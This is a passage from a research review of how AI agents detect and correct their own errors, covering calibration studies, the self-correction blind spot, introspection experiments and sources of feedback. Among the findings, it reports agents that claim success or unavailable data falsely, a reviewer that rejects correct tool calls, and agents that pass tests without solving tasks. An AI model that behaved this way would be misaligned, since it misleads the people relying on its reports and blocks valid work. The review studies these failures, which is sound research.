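The ranges for Sonnet and Haiku come from the pass marks in Cao and colleagues' grading. After solving, all nine models ranked their answers better than chance, but six had an ECE above 0.4, much like the overconfident model in the example. Recalibration helped most of them. A small classifier that combined both scores lowered GPT-OSS's ECE to 0.056, but Opus 4.6's rose to 0.193. The researchers chose each classifier from 134 candidates using the same 100 problems, so these results are probably slightly better than they would be on new problems.

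Trinity solved only 4% of the problems, so its AUROC depends on the confidence it gave to just four correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 solved 58%, which may have made calibration easier, since a model with that accuracy would look well calibrated if it gave every answer 60% confidence.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a model has spotted a mistake, because a model that is less confident on problems that look hard would rank its answers well without examining any of them. Gemini 3 Flash and Trinity each had a higher AUROC before solving the problems, when they had no answers to examine, than afterwards.

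Repeated attempts at the same problem are a better test, because the difficulty stays fixed. Sonnet 4.6's confidence hardly varied between such attempts, with a median standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across different problems. Cao and colleagues had the model try each of 100 problems four times and kept the attempt with the highest confidence. Accuracy was 44%, the same as for the first attempt, although at least one of the four attempts was right on 53% of the problems. The model's confidence helped predict which problems it was likely to get wrong, but was little help in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the same problem.

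Cao and colleagues compared the length of reasoning across levels of confidence and found that models didn't consistently reason longer about problems they expected to fail, which they would have done if they acted on their confidence. Several open-weight models wrote more when they were confident. The Anthropic models often wrote less, as expected if they use their confidence, so the claim in the paper's title, that models don't act on what they know, fits them less well. Confidence stated after solving is a poor test because it can't have determined the length of the reasoning before it. Confidence stated before solving could have, but it didn't reliably lead to more work on doubtful problems. This is the monitoring without control that Nelson and Narens described, and Cao and colleagues then built a harness that supplies the control from outside.

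Models have more trouble predicting their own success when a task combines several skills, as agent tasks usually do. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites MIRROR, a test of sixteen models from eight labs. The models failed to predict how they would do on combined tasks, and their ability to judge their performance in one area often didn't carry over to another.

### Finding the fault in an agent's record

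An agent can take a hundred steps before it fails, so knowing that a run went badly is only a start. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, collected 1,821 trajectories, the full records of agents' actions and what came back from the environment. The agents were playing text adventures, working in household, science and grid-world simulators, shopping online and planning group trips. Annotators marked where each run went wrong and why. The researchers then questioned two models from 2025 about the trajectories:

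| Question | Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there room for improvement? | accuracy | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Which steps were at fault? | average overlap with the marked steps | 0.460 | 0.569 |
| What kind of failure was it, given the right steps? | accuracy | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| What caused it, given the right steps? | score from a model acting as judge, out of 1 | 0.597 | 0.754 |

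A separate analysis tested detection, location and diagnosis in that order, and a trajectory had to pass each stage to reach the next. Fewer than 30% of trajectories passed all three stages with either model, and wrong diagnoses caused the largest share of failures.

The location stage is fairly strict. The answer's range of steps must overlap the annotated range by at least 0.6, measured as the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in at least one. If the annotators marked steps 10 to 19, an answer of 12 to 21 shares 8 of 12 steps and passes, while 13 to 22 shares 7 of 13 and fails. Two AI annotators worked independently before a human expert settled their differences. They often disagreed about the kind of failure, especially in the text adventures and the grid world, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable alternatives.

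The detection figures make the models look much better at detecting errors than they are. The dataset keeps only trajectories that contain a failure, so a model that always reported room for improvement would score close to 100%. The question also invites criticism more than "Is this solution correct?" would. Even so, on the group travel plans, where errors were subtler, Qwen3-32B detected a problem in only 60% of trajectories and GPT-4.1 in 66%.

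Correctly diagnosing a failure seems to help an agent avoid repeating it. Huang and colleagues showed agents a trajectory containing a failure, then placed them just before a similar failure could occur. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided a repeat in 48.5% of cases when the model had correctly detected, located and diagnosed the first failure, and in 37.3% of other cases. The counts imply that when the model found the right steps but gave the wrong diagnosis, agents avoided a repeat about 21% of the time.

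Reflexion's note about the mug and the lamp helped despite its poor diagnosis, but these results suggest that this was luck. A confident explanation of the wrong problem may steer an agent away from the real one. However, the link between accurate diagnosis and later success is only a correlation, and mistakes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid.

BenchTrace uses explicit questions about trajectories from many different agents, but an agent at work has to notice its own mistakes without a prompt. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks of long tool-use tasks and used GPT-5.6 Terra to identify its errors. The agent made errors in 19.5% of steps and later recovered from 18.7% of those. It fixed every error in only 14.2% of the trajectories that contained any. On τ²-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated customer, that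 figure was 3.4%.

These are recovery rates, so an agent that notices an error but can't undo it still counts as a failure. But some of the errors were easy to undo. In one successful recovery, an agent had to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It requested the exchange rate and set the limit to 20,000 in the same step, before it had seen the converted figure. When the tools returned their results, it recognised that the limit should have been 2,857.14 dollars and corrected it.

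Errors are harder to catch when no tool reports them. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested more than ten models on 10,626 cases in which agents made several tool calls in parallel. Even the strongest models struggled with implicit tool failures and errors that spread from one parallel branch to others.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model that misses an error in its own work may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by presenting the same error in two ways. For the question "What is 1 + 1?", Tsui started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue. The model ended its reply without correcting the error. When Tsui put the same words in the user's message instead, the model explained that the answer was 2.

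Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as a proportion:

```
blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply)
                 / (share corrected in the user's message)
```

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% of the time when it is in its own reply, the blind spot is 75%. A value of zero means the model corrects both equally often, and a negative value means it corrects its own errors more often than the user's. The test counts only right final answers, so a model that notices an error but fails to fix it gets no credit.

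The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in long reasoning, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The errors ranged from trivial slips to flawed solutions to hard maths problems. A further test on logic and object-tracking puzzles gave a similar average, 62.8%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On grade-school maths, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 91.6% of errors in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer making and then correcting a mistake.

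Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's share of right answers rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, which shows that it already had the knowledge it needed. But every item in these tests contained an error, so they can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui also compared the activations of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in the two conditions. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They differed in a consistent pattern, and subtracting that pattern while the model processed its own error made it correct more errors. The pattern may not represent authorship, however. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message but continues the same reply after an error in its own. The experiment therefore changes both who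 wrote the error and where the model responds to it, so the models may be more likely to object at the start of a turn than in the middle of one.

A revision loop like Self-Refine puts the draft in a new prompt, as if it came from a user, which should avoid much of the blind spot as Tsui defines it. But this helps only if the model can recognise the errors there, and a draft contains the model's natural errors, which are harder to detect than planted ones. When Tsui put errors that models had really made in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

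### Other agents' mistakes and leniency

The gap also appears in tool use. For *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built ReflecTool-Bench from 968 conversations involving 88 software tools, and planted errors in what both the user and the assistant did. In one task, models criticised a conversation between other parties. In the other, they had to find and repair mistakes in their own earlier tool use. The 12 models reliably found users' errors but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse on the second task than on the first.

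Part of that drop may occur because the second task also requires a repair. The difference in results between users' and assistants' errors may also arise because the two make different kinds of mistakes. A user might leave out a date, while an assistant might pass a plausible but wrong value to a tool. Tsui's test avoids this problem by keeping the error identical, but its errors are mostly in maths. Together the two studies provide decent evidence that models are worse at handling errors in their own work, but they don't establish how much worse.

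These results don't show that models mark their own work more leniently than they would mark the same work by someone else. The high ECE figures from Cao and colleagues may reflect generosity towards any answer, since their models rated only their own. The same limitation applies to the Self-Refine experiments, where ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of its own maths answers. To measure leniency, researchers would have to show a model the same action under different authors' names, keep the text in the same position, and ask for a mark each time.

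### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal explanation. They describe text generation as a chain of internal states *h*, one for each token *t*, in which every state equals the previous one plus an update. An error is a small disturbance to an early state. Multiplying together the sensitivities of each state to the one before gives a matrix *F* that describes how the disturbance changes along the chain:

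```
h_t = h_(t−1) + f(h_(t−1), earlier tokens)
J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)
F   = product of J_t over all T steps
```

The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *F*. Roughly, applying *F* repeatedly shrinks every disturbance if ρ is below 1 and amplifies at least one if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an amplified error then shapes the model's later predictions and the model treats it as correct.

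The theory assumes that the sensitivities have an upper limit, that states follow the formula above with a differentiable update, and that *F* has a single leading eigenvalue. The assumption about states is doubtful because in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the "previous state plus an update" structure runs from one layer to the next for a single token, not from one token to the next. A separate result about training also assumes that each update to the model is small.

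A further assumption, which appears only in the proof, is that an outside error enters as a fixed token and the model's own error enters as a disturbance to its internal state. In the experiment, Tsui inserted both errors as text, so the theory explains a difference that the experiment didn't contain. The proof also assumes that an amplified error is harder to detect, but it could just as well be easier, since it leaves a larger trace.

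The formula for correction words such as "Wait" has the most obvious problem. It requires a word's effect κ, which lies between 0 and 1, to exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1.5, the theory predicts a blind spot, but the threshold is −0.2, so even a word with no effect passes. The threshold rises to 0.33 when ρ is 0.5, although there should then be no blind spot to remove. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions closely matched measured blind spots in four models, but that match doesn't fix the problem with the threshold.

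### What models can report about their internal states

A model might have better information about its errors than its answers reveal. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested a model's access to its internal states with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a live measurement of it. The researchers labelled example sentences according to a particular weighted combination of the model's activations. After seeing these examples in its prompt, the model had to report the label for new text or shift its activations towards a target.

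Models did this better with more examples, and when the direction had a clear meaning or accounted for more of the variation in their activations. The directions they could handle covered only a small part of their internal activity.

A model's activations depend on the text it reads, so a model asked to label its own activations could work out the label from the text without consulting its internal state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained classifiers on the input text alone, and these predicted the labels as well as the models did. By contrast, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing part of a model's internal state while keeping the text fixed changed the model's report.

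That result shows that the internal state influences the report, which classifiers reading the text can't explain, but it doesn't show that the model recognises the state as its own. If someone alters a model's internal state, the model may respond as if its input had been different, and its report will change for that reason. Singh and colleagues examined experiments in which models had to detect such tampering and found that the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from a change to the input. The models may have detected something odd without identifying its source.

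Claims that models can control their activations face a similar objection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) found that earlier positive results could come from superficial strategies. For example, if the feedback shows that cheerful sentences score well, a model can raise its score by writing them, without any access to its activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments designed to separate this strategy from real control, and found limited real control.

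Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted concepts directly into models' activations and asked whether the models noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed and named the concept, but Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Some models could also distinguish their own earlier output from text that the researcher had inserted as if they had written it. This complicates Tsui's test, which assumes that a model takes inserted text for its own. A model that recognised the insertion might treat the error as someone else's, and the test would then underestimate its blind spot.

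A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any insertion, but its internal layers carried clear signs of one, which faded towards the output. After the prompt explained how introspection in language models might work, the model reported 39.9% of insertions, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If errors leave similar traces, researchers might detect them by reading the activations even when the model expresses no doubt.

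The evidence remains unsettled. In *LLM Introspection*, a December review, Shiller (2026) repeated several of these experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy", and found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. The models most likely to really introspect are the leading companies' own, and outside researchers can't inspect their activations.

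Reliable introspection would not guarantee reliable error detection. Li and colleagues left error monitoring and confidence judgements to future studies, and the concepts in the insertion experiments were not mistakes. A model can also report its internal state accurately and still be wrong about the world, as the booking agent would have been if it had reported that it was treating the €92 flight as available.

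## What different sources of feedback add

The booking agent needed a seat count from the airline. Other errors require different information, which an agent can get from six main sources. Sources lower in this table generally give more definite answers, but to narrower questions.

| Source | What it can add | How it can be wrong or incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own critique | A second reading of the same material | It may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error |
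| Another model's review | A fresh reading, sometimes with other instructions, training or documents | The reviewer may reject good work |
| Tools and the environment | Facts about the world and the effects of actions | A reading may be out of date, or show only that a command ran |
| The user | What the user wants, and facts that only the user knows | Corrections are often brief, and users miss errors |
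| Executable tests | Whether a program gives the expected result on chosen inputs | Tests leave out cases, and a failure may not reveal the fault |
| A proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | The statement may not express what its author meant |

Better feedback doesn't guarantee a better revision. The model may not use it, and a fresh attempt without any feedback may do just as well. The most useful experiments therefore compare revision using feedback with extra attempts that use the same amount of compute.

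### Self-critique and informed criticism

An agent that criticises its own work gets another chance to use the information it already has. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much self-criticism helps agents that search the web and write long, cited reports. Three models wrote reports on 50 research tasks, and another model marked each report against criteria that experts had written for that task.

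For the second draft, the agents either reflected on their report without help or received process-level feedback. This feedback described weaknesses in the research, such as topics that needed more depth or kinds of evidence to look for, and left the agent to find the material. The agents that received it then got a second round, based on their new draft. The average scores were:

| Model | First draft | Second draft, self-reflection | Second draft, process-level feedback | Third draft, process-level feedback |
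| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Self-reflection led the agents to run more searches and read more sources, but they didn't direct this effort at the gaps in their reports. After self-reflection, GPT-4.1 met 15.6% of the criteria it had previously missed (the correction rate) and no longer met 14.7% of those it had previously met (the corruption rate). Process-level feedback raised the correction rate to 36.9% but didn't reduce the corruption rate, which was 16.9%.

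That became a problem in the third draft, when the agents had fewer criteria left to gain and more to lose. GPT-4.1 gained 219 criteria and lost 281. The harness required the agents to rewrite the whole report each time, and GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its citations from the second draft. DeepSeek kept 54%, lost 9% of the criteria it had met, and continued to improve. These results suggest a plausible link between keeping old material and avoiding losses, but three models are too few to establish it.

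The feedback was unusually well informed. Sabharwal and colleagues generated it with a separate call to GPT-4.1, which was given the criteria the report had met and missed, along with the judge's explanations for the misses. They told the model not to repeat the criteria, but it could still target the report's known weaknesses. The gains of 8 to 15 points therefore show how much agents can improve with very well-targeted feedback, and a reviewer without the grading criteria would probably help less.

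An agent can receive well-aimed criticism and still fail to find the source it needs. GPT-4.1, for example, received feedback to use quarterly filings for a report on the finances of the exchange operator CME Group. It then said one of the cash-flow figures was unavailable and left out a debt it had previously listed correctly, and its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

### A reviewer that checks actions before they run

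Feedback on a purchase is of little use after the payment, unlike feedback on a finished draft of a report. In *Reinforced Agent*, an Apple study by Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), a reviewer reads the agent's proposed tool call and the conversation before the harness runs the call. If the reviewer finds an error, it explains the error to the agent, which then tries again.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both the agent and the reviewer, with up to five rounds of review for each response. The reviewer knew nothing about the customer or the company that the agent didn't know. Its only advantage was a separate prompt that asked it to judge the response, so the arrangement is closer to self-critique than the word "reviewer" suggests. The test was τ²-bench, whose simulated customers need help with flights, shopping or telephone service. The pass rates, in per cent and averaged over three runs,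 were:

| Domain | Agent alone | With reviewer | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 42.0 | 40.7 | −1.3 |
| Retail | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 |
| Telecom | 41.2 | 64.0 | +22.8 |
| Average | 48.7 | 55.8 | +7.1 |

All of the gain came from telecom. The reviewer slightly lowered the other two scores, but the paper gives no margins of error, so those changes could be noise. A user who saw only the average might add the same reviewer to an airline agent and make conversations take more than twice as long without improving the results.

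Ta and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. A type's share of failures can rise just because the total number of failures falls, so the last two columns below use the average pass rates to convert the shares into approximate failures per 100 tasks.

| Type of failure | Share before | Share with reviewer | Per 100 tasks before | Per 100 tasks with reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
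| Breaking a policy | 31% | 18% | 15.9 | 8.0 |
| Missing context | 24% | 15% | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Wrong tool | 19% | 22% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Wrong arguments | 16% | 18% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Excess talk | 10% | 27% | 5.1 | 11.9 |

The reviewer roughly halved policy violations. In one example, it stopped an airline agent from booking a flight before checking that seats were available, a check the airline's policy required. The reviewer made almost no difference to the number of failures from wrong tools and wrong arguments, although each made up a larger share of all failures. Failures from excess talk more than doubled.

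The extra talk seems to come from an over-sceptical reviewer. The problem first appeared on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a set of single requests where only the tool call counts. The reviewer kept rejecting correct calls as incomplete because they came without results or an answer for the user, even though the harness hadn't run the calls yet. This led to pointless rounds in 23% of cases. The rate fell to 8% after the researchers told the reviewer that a tool call on its own is a complete response and that it should judge only whether the call is right.

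Some of the reviewer's scepticism may have been useful. BFCL includes requests that none of the available tools can serve, so the agent should make no call. The original reviewer raised accuracy on these requests from 84.9% to 89.6%. With a later prompt that told the reviewer not to be pedantic, accuracy was 84.6% in the full results but 90.4% in a separate experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A prompt written specifically for τ²-bench also did worse than the original, averaging 52.9%.

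### The 3:1 benefit-to-risk ratio

Ta and colleagues report that a different reviewer, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, had a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3:1 on BFCL. The ratio divides a "helpfulness" of 36.8% by a "harmfulness" of 11.7%. According to the abstract, helpfulness is the percentage of the agent's errors that feedback corrects, and harmfulness is the percentage of correct responses that it spoils. Those are the correction and corruption rates, so the accuracy identity should give the overall effect. The agent's baseline on BFCL requests that do need a tool was 90.9%:

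```
change = (1 − 0.909) × 0.368 − 0.909 × 0.117
       = 0.033 − 0.106
       = −0.073
```

That is a loss of 7.3 points, yet the paper reports a rise to 91.8%. At this baseline, a reviewer needs a ratio of about 10:1 to break even. A different baseline would not make the figures consistent either. If the reviewer spoiled 11.7% of correct responses, at most 88.3% could be correct afterwards, even if the agent had started with a perfect score.

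The paper's section on metrics instead defines both figures as percentages of all test cases. That definition doesn't fit the results either, because the reviewer can't have corrected errors in 36.8% of cases when the agent was wrong in only 9.1%.

The two rates may cover only cases in which the reviewer asked for a change. If it did so in about 3.6% of cases, they would produce the reported gain of 0.9 points, but the paper doesn't define them that way. The accuracy scores can be used without the ratio, and the ratio shouldn't guide anyone's decision to add a reviewer.

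### What the environment reports back

Neither kind of critique can establish whether a robot has picked up a block. Tools and environments can, but their output often covers less than the agent needs to know. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that accept images as well as text. In one benchmark, CALVIN, a simulated robot must complete five goals in a row. The models' code caused an error in 65 of 100 attempts. In 62 of those, the model later produced code that ran, but only three of those 62 attempts completed all five goals. An error message can help an agent repair its program, but the repaired program may still fail at the task.

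More specific feedback helps if the agent acts on it. In a household simulator, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.8 Flash both cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. The action succeeded but met only one of three goal conditions, because the simulator treats the bathtub and its basin as separate objects. Gemini then moved the soap to the basin and met all three conditions, while DeepSeek stopped after the first placement. In other tasks, models told a simulated body to sit, reported that it was seated and ended the attempt, although the simulator's check found that it wasn't sitting as required.

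An agent can succeed more often after feedback without having learned what went wrong. Aphale and Singh (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* by giving some agents the wrong feedback. They collected 252 failed programs that a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had written for a simulated robot arm. A set of rules labelled each failure, and a fixed table turned the label into advice, such as an instruction to lift the object after grasping it. The model then had five new tries from the original scene.

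| Advice before each retry | Failures recovered |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| The same advice every time | 86.1% |

Matched advice beat plain retries even with equal token budgets, by 14.7 points at 5,000 tokens. But mismatched advice did just as well, though the margin of error allows a difference of about five points in either direction. The gain therefore apparently came from useful tips about the task. If so, the agent can be given them before it fails. A prompt that included fixed advice from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although its wording differed in other ways too.

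Generic advice can reduce recovery when it doesn't fit the task. On a task that required the robot to hold a nut by its rim, the advice was to grasp objects at the centre, and recovery fell from 97.5% with plain retries to 82.5%. On one task, a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, recovered 52 of 55 failures with or without advice.

### Corrections from users

Agents can't look up some facts with any tool. SAMI, an agent at Georgia Tech, introduces online students to others with similar interests, and has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. It uses ChatGPT to extract details such as hobbies and locations from students' introductions. Sometimes it invents a detail, misses one or misreads the context, for example by recording a city where a student used to live as their current home. A correct record can also become outdated, such as when a student moves from Chicago to Seattle.

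*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes a second layer for SAMI that runs when a student complains. It compares the complaint with written descriptions of SAMI's tasks to find the one that went wrong. It then looks up the student's record and original post, classifies the error, runs a revision function written for that task, and explains the change to the student. In this report's terms, the second layer is a meta level that acts on an object level, but the user does the monitoring.

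The researchers tested SAMI on 20 cases built from real student data, five for each kind of problem. They planted the errors and wrote the complaints themselves. SAMI identified the task and the kind of error in 15 cases, revised its records correctly in 18 and gave a good explanation in all 20. Every correct diagnosis led to a correct revision, and three revisions were right despite a wrong diagnosis.

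SAMI struggled with brief complaints such as "It's ML for Trading", which Kim and colleagues used deliberately because students write that way. When they tried longer messages that also identified the incorrect entry, SAMI handled all 20 cases. Asking the student one more question might therefore help more than a better reasoning module.

The test was too small to estimate the success rate reliably. It included no mistaken complaints, so it can't show whether SAMI would change a correct record when a user is wrong. It also lacked a simpler system for comparison, such as ChatGPT given the complaint and permission to edit the record.

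### Test results and program traces

A failed test can show that a program returned 7 where the test expected 9, or only that the program failed. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) points out that an agent that sees every failing check can use the results for diagnosis, unlike one that sees only a final verdict.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, put this in mathematical form. Suppose a program has a fault on one unknown line, *L*, and fails a test. The trace τ records the value of every variable at each step, *y* is the value that the program returns, and *b* is the verdict, pass or fail. The trace determines the returned value, which in turn determines the verdict, so each contains at most as much information about the fault as the one before:

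```
I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)
```

The mutual information *I*(*L*; *b*) measures, in bits, how much the verdict reduces uncertainty about the fault's location. A verdict can provide at most one bit, and usually provides far less. Picking the right fix from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, but trying one of them yields only about 0.011 bits on average. An agent that sees only verdicts therefore has to rely mainly on its own guesses about where to look.

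The inequality limits how much information the feedback contains. It doesn't guarantee that a model can use that information, and a long trace may distract the model from the important part.

To find out, Adnan and Kuhn ran four Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, through an ordinary repair loop with error messages. They collected the tasks that still failed after five repairs because the program gave a wrong result. Each model then had six more calls per task. In one condition it wrote six independent programs, and in the other it repeated the loop with a trace of the first failing test written into the program as comments. These are the totals for all four models:

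| Benchmark | Remaining failures | Solved by fresh programs | Solved with a trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 |

On BigCodeBench, the model solved more than a fifth of the tasks that the ordinary loop had failed when it wrote new programs from scratch, probably because the loop kept editing a bad first attempt. The model resubmitted exactly the same code in 28% of the ordinary loop's retries, compared with 8% when it received traces. More information was not always better, since the model solved only 261 tasks when it received traces of every failing test.

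The advantage of traces on BigCodeBench was larger for bigger models. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 58 tasks with traces and 34 with fresh programs. Traces didn't help on LiveCodeBench, which consists of algorithmic problems. They gave no clear gain even on the visible tests, which give the model more information than the hidden ones, where it learns only that a test failed. Adnan and Kuhn's explanation is that a trace can expose a slip, such as a wrong condition, but a program with the wrong algorithm may carry out every step as written.

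Their experiment can't show whether ordinary error messages work better than fresh attempts, because it started from tasks on which error messages had failed. Two other studies compared the two approaches and got conflicting results. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did no better with real test feedback than with a placebo. For the two smallest models, just including their own failed program in the prompt lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 points compared with starting afresh.

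*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair with error messages used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than independent attempts on HumanEval, with comparable or better pass rates. The study sampled the independent attempts more randomly than the repairs, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference. Both results could also be right if only stronger models can learn from a failed program without copying its mistakes.

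Detailed messages may add little when the fault is easy to find. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), models repaired 94% of Java programs that had compilation errors when given the compiler's messages, and 92% when given "simple feedback".

Any set of tests can miss errors, as Reflexion's model-written tests did, and an agent can sometimes pass tests without solving the problem.

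### Errors from a proof checker

Tests check only chosen inputs, while a proof can cover every input that a formal statement allows. Lean is a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. When Lean rejects a step, it returns an error and often the goals that remain to be proved. *OProver* (2026) lists typical responses to this feedback found in its prover's records. For example, the model adds an intermediate result or splits the problem into cases after an unsolved goal, and it rewrites the expression after a type mismatch.

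Other checkers are less informative. Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, can give errors so ambiguous that the model has to infer the root cause. The system in *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) therefore writes a counterexample before it attempts a repair.

A verified proof doesn't show that error messages helped to find it, since the system could have generated proofs blindly until one passed. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) compared blind generation with repair based on error messages, using small models. The prover proposes several candidates for each step of a proof. When Lean rejects one, a second model sees the failed step and the error and tries to fix it. With eight candidates per step, one repair attempt raised the share of theorems proved from 34.8% to 38.7%, and further attempts added little.

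A single repair attempt failed to fix most rejected proof steps. It fixed 14.6% of steps that had made no progress but only 1.8% of those with a type mismatch, which often need a different approach to the proof.

It is less clear whether repair is worth the time. With five candidates and one repair, the prover took an average of 192 seconds per theorem and proved 33.5% of them. With eight candidates and no repair, it took 201 seconds and proved 34.8%. Deng and colleagues consider such averages misleading because attempts that run out of time inflate them. They prefer to compare results under the same time limit per theorem. With eight candidates and a 600-second limit, repair added 2.8 percentage points. But a search without repair can run out of candidates early and leave the rest of its time unused. The repair model is also larger than the one that proposes the steps, so part of the gain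 may come from using a stronger model.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison using a strong model. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to prove 100 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. It either wrote each proof independently or saw its previous attempt and Lean's errors before writing the next. With the same number of attempts, it solved far more problems when it had this feedback. The researchers then added notes the model kept for itself and tools to search Lean's library, but neither helped as much as the feedback.

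With 20 independent proofs per problem, each of the four models in the study solved about 5%. The full agent, with notes, search tools and up to 50 rounds, solved 54.7% of the complete benchmark. The agent also had more attempts and a larger reasoning budget, so the difference doesn't measure what Lean's error messages add. The more careful comparison, on 100 problems, equalises the number of proofs but not the number of tokens, because a proof written after reading an earlier attempt and its errors uses more tokens than one written from scratch. However, Requena and colleagues report that the loop was also more cost-effective.

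The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of Lean's error messages from the effect of seeing the previous proof. Seeing a failed program hurt the performance of small code models, so the error messages probably account for much of the improvement, but a strong model may also be better than a small one at building on a partly correct proof. *Compile to Compress* (2026) likewise reports gains from compiler-guided revision within fixed budgets.

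A precise error message doesn't help a model that keeps making the same mistake. In 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, the model tried to load a part of Lean's library that Lean couldn't find. The compiler identifies this mistake exactly, and the prompt stated which version to use. The two Claude models made the mistake in about 1% or less of their failed attempts, and they proved around three times as many theorems.

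Newer models can do much more with such a loop. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in a benchmark of verified Rust programs. After each failed attempt, the model received the error messages from Verus, the verifier. Verus accepted 18 proofs at the first attempt and 49 within ten. The study did not test ten independent attempts without this feedback, so it is unclear how many of the extra 31 proofs depended on the error messages. The reference proofs had also been public for months, and the model may have seen them in training.

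In the main experiment, the researchers translated all 1,007 problems into Lean, and Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. Lean accepted 71% at the first official check, but the model may have already used feedback on these, because it could run Lean as often as it liked before submitting a proof.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. If the statement leaves out a requirement, a program that ignores it can still have a valid proof. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore had to check their translated specifications by other means. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of them, and reviews of the others found no errors. But for 178 specifications, reviewers checked only a sample of 40, so a mistake in one of the remaining 138 could have gone unnoticed even though Lean had accepted the proof.

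## How errors persist and spread over long tasks

An agent's mistakes usually change the situation that its later steps start from, as when it books the wrong hotel or makes a bad edit to a database. Writing proofs in Lean is an exception, because the proof checker can reject a hundred attempts without changing the theorem. An agent's harness also usually keeps the mistake in the transcript, so the model rereads it at every step. Revising a trajectory is therefore harder than writing a better answer to a single question. The model has to find the step that went wrong, work out which later steps depended on it, and undo their effects where it still can.

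Few long runs are free of errors. Li and Cai found at least one error in 84% of the Qwen3-8B tool-use trajectories they examined, and in 96% of those on τ²-bench.

### One wrong date in a five-step task

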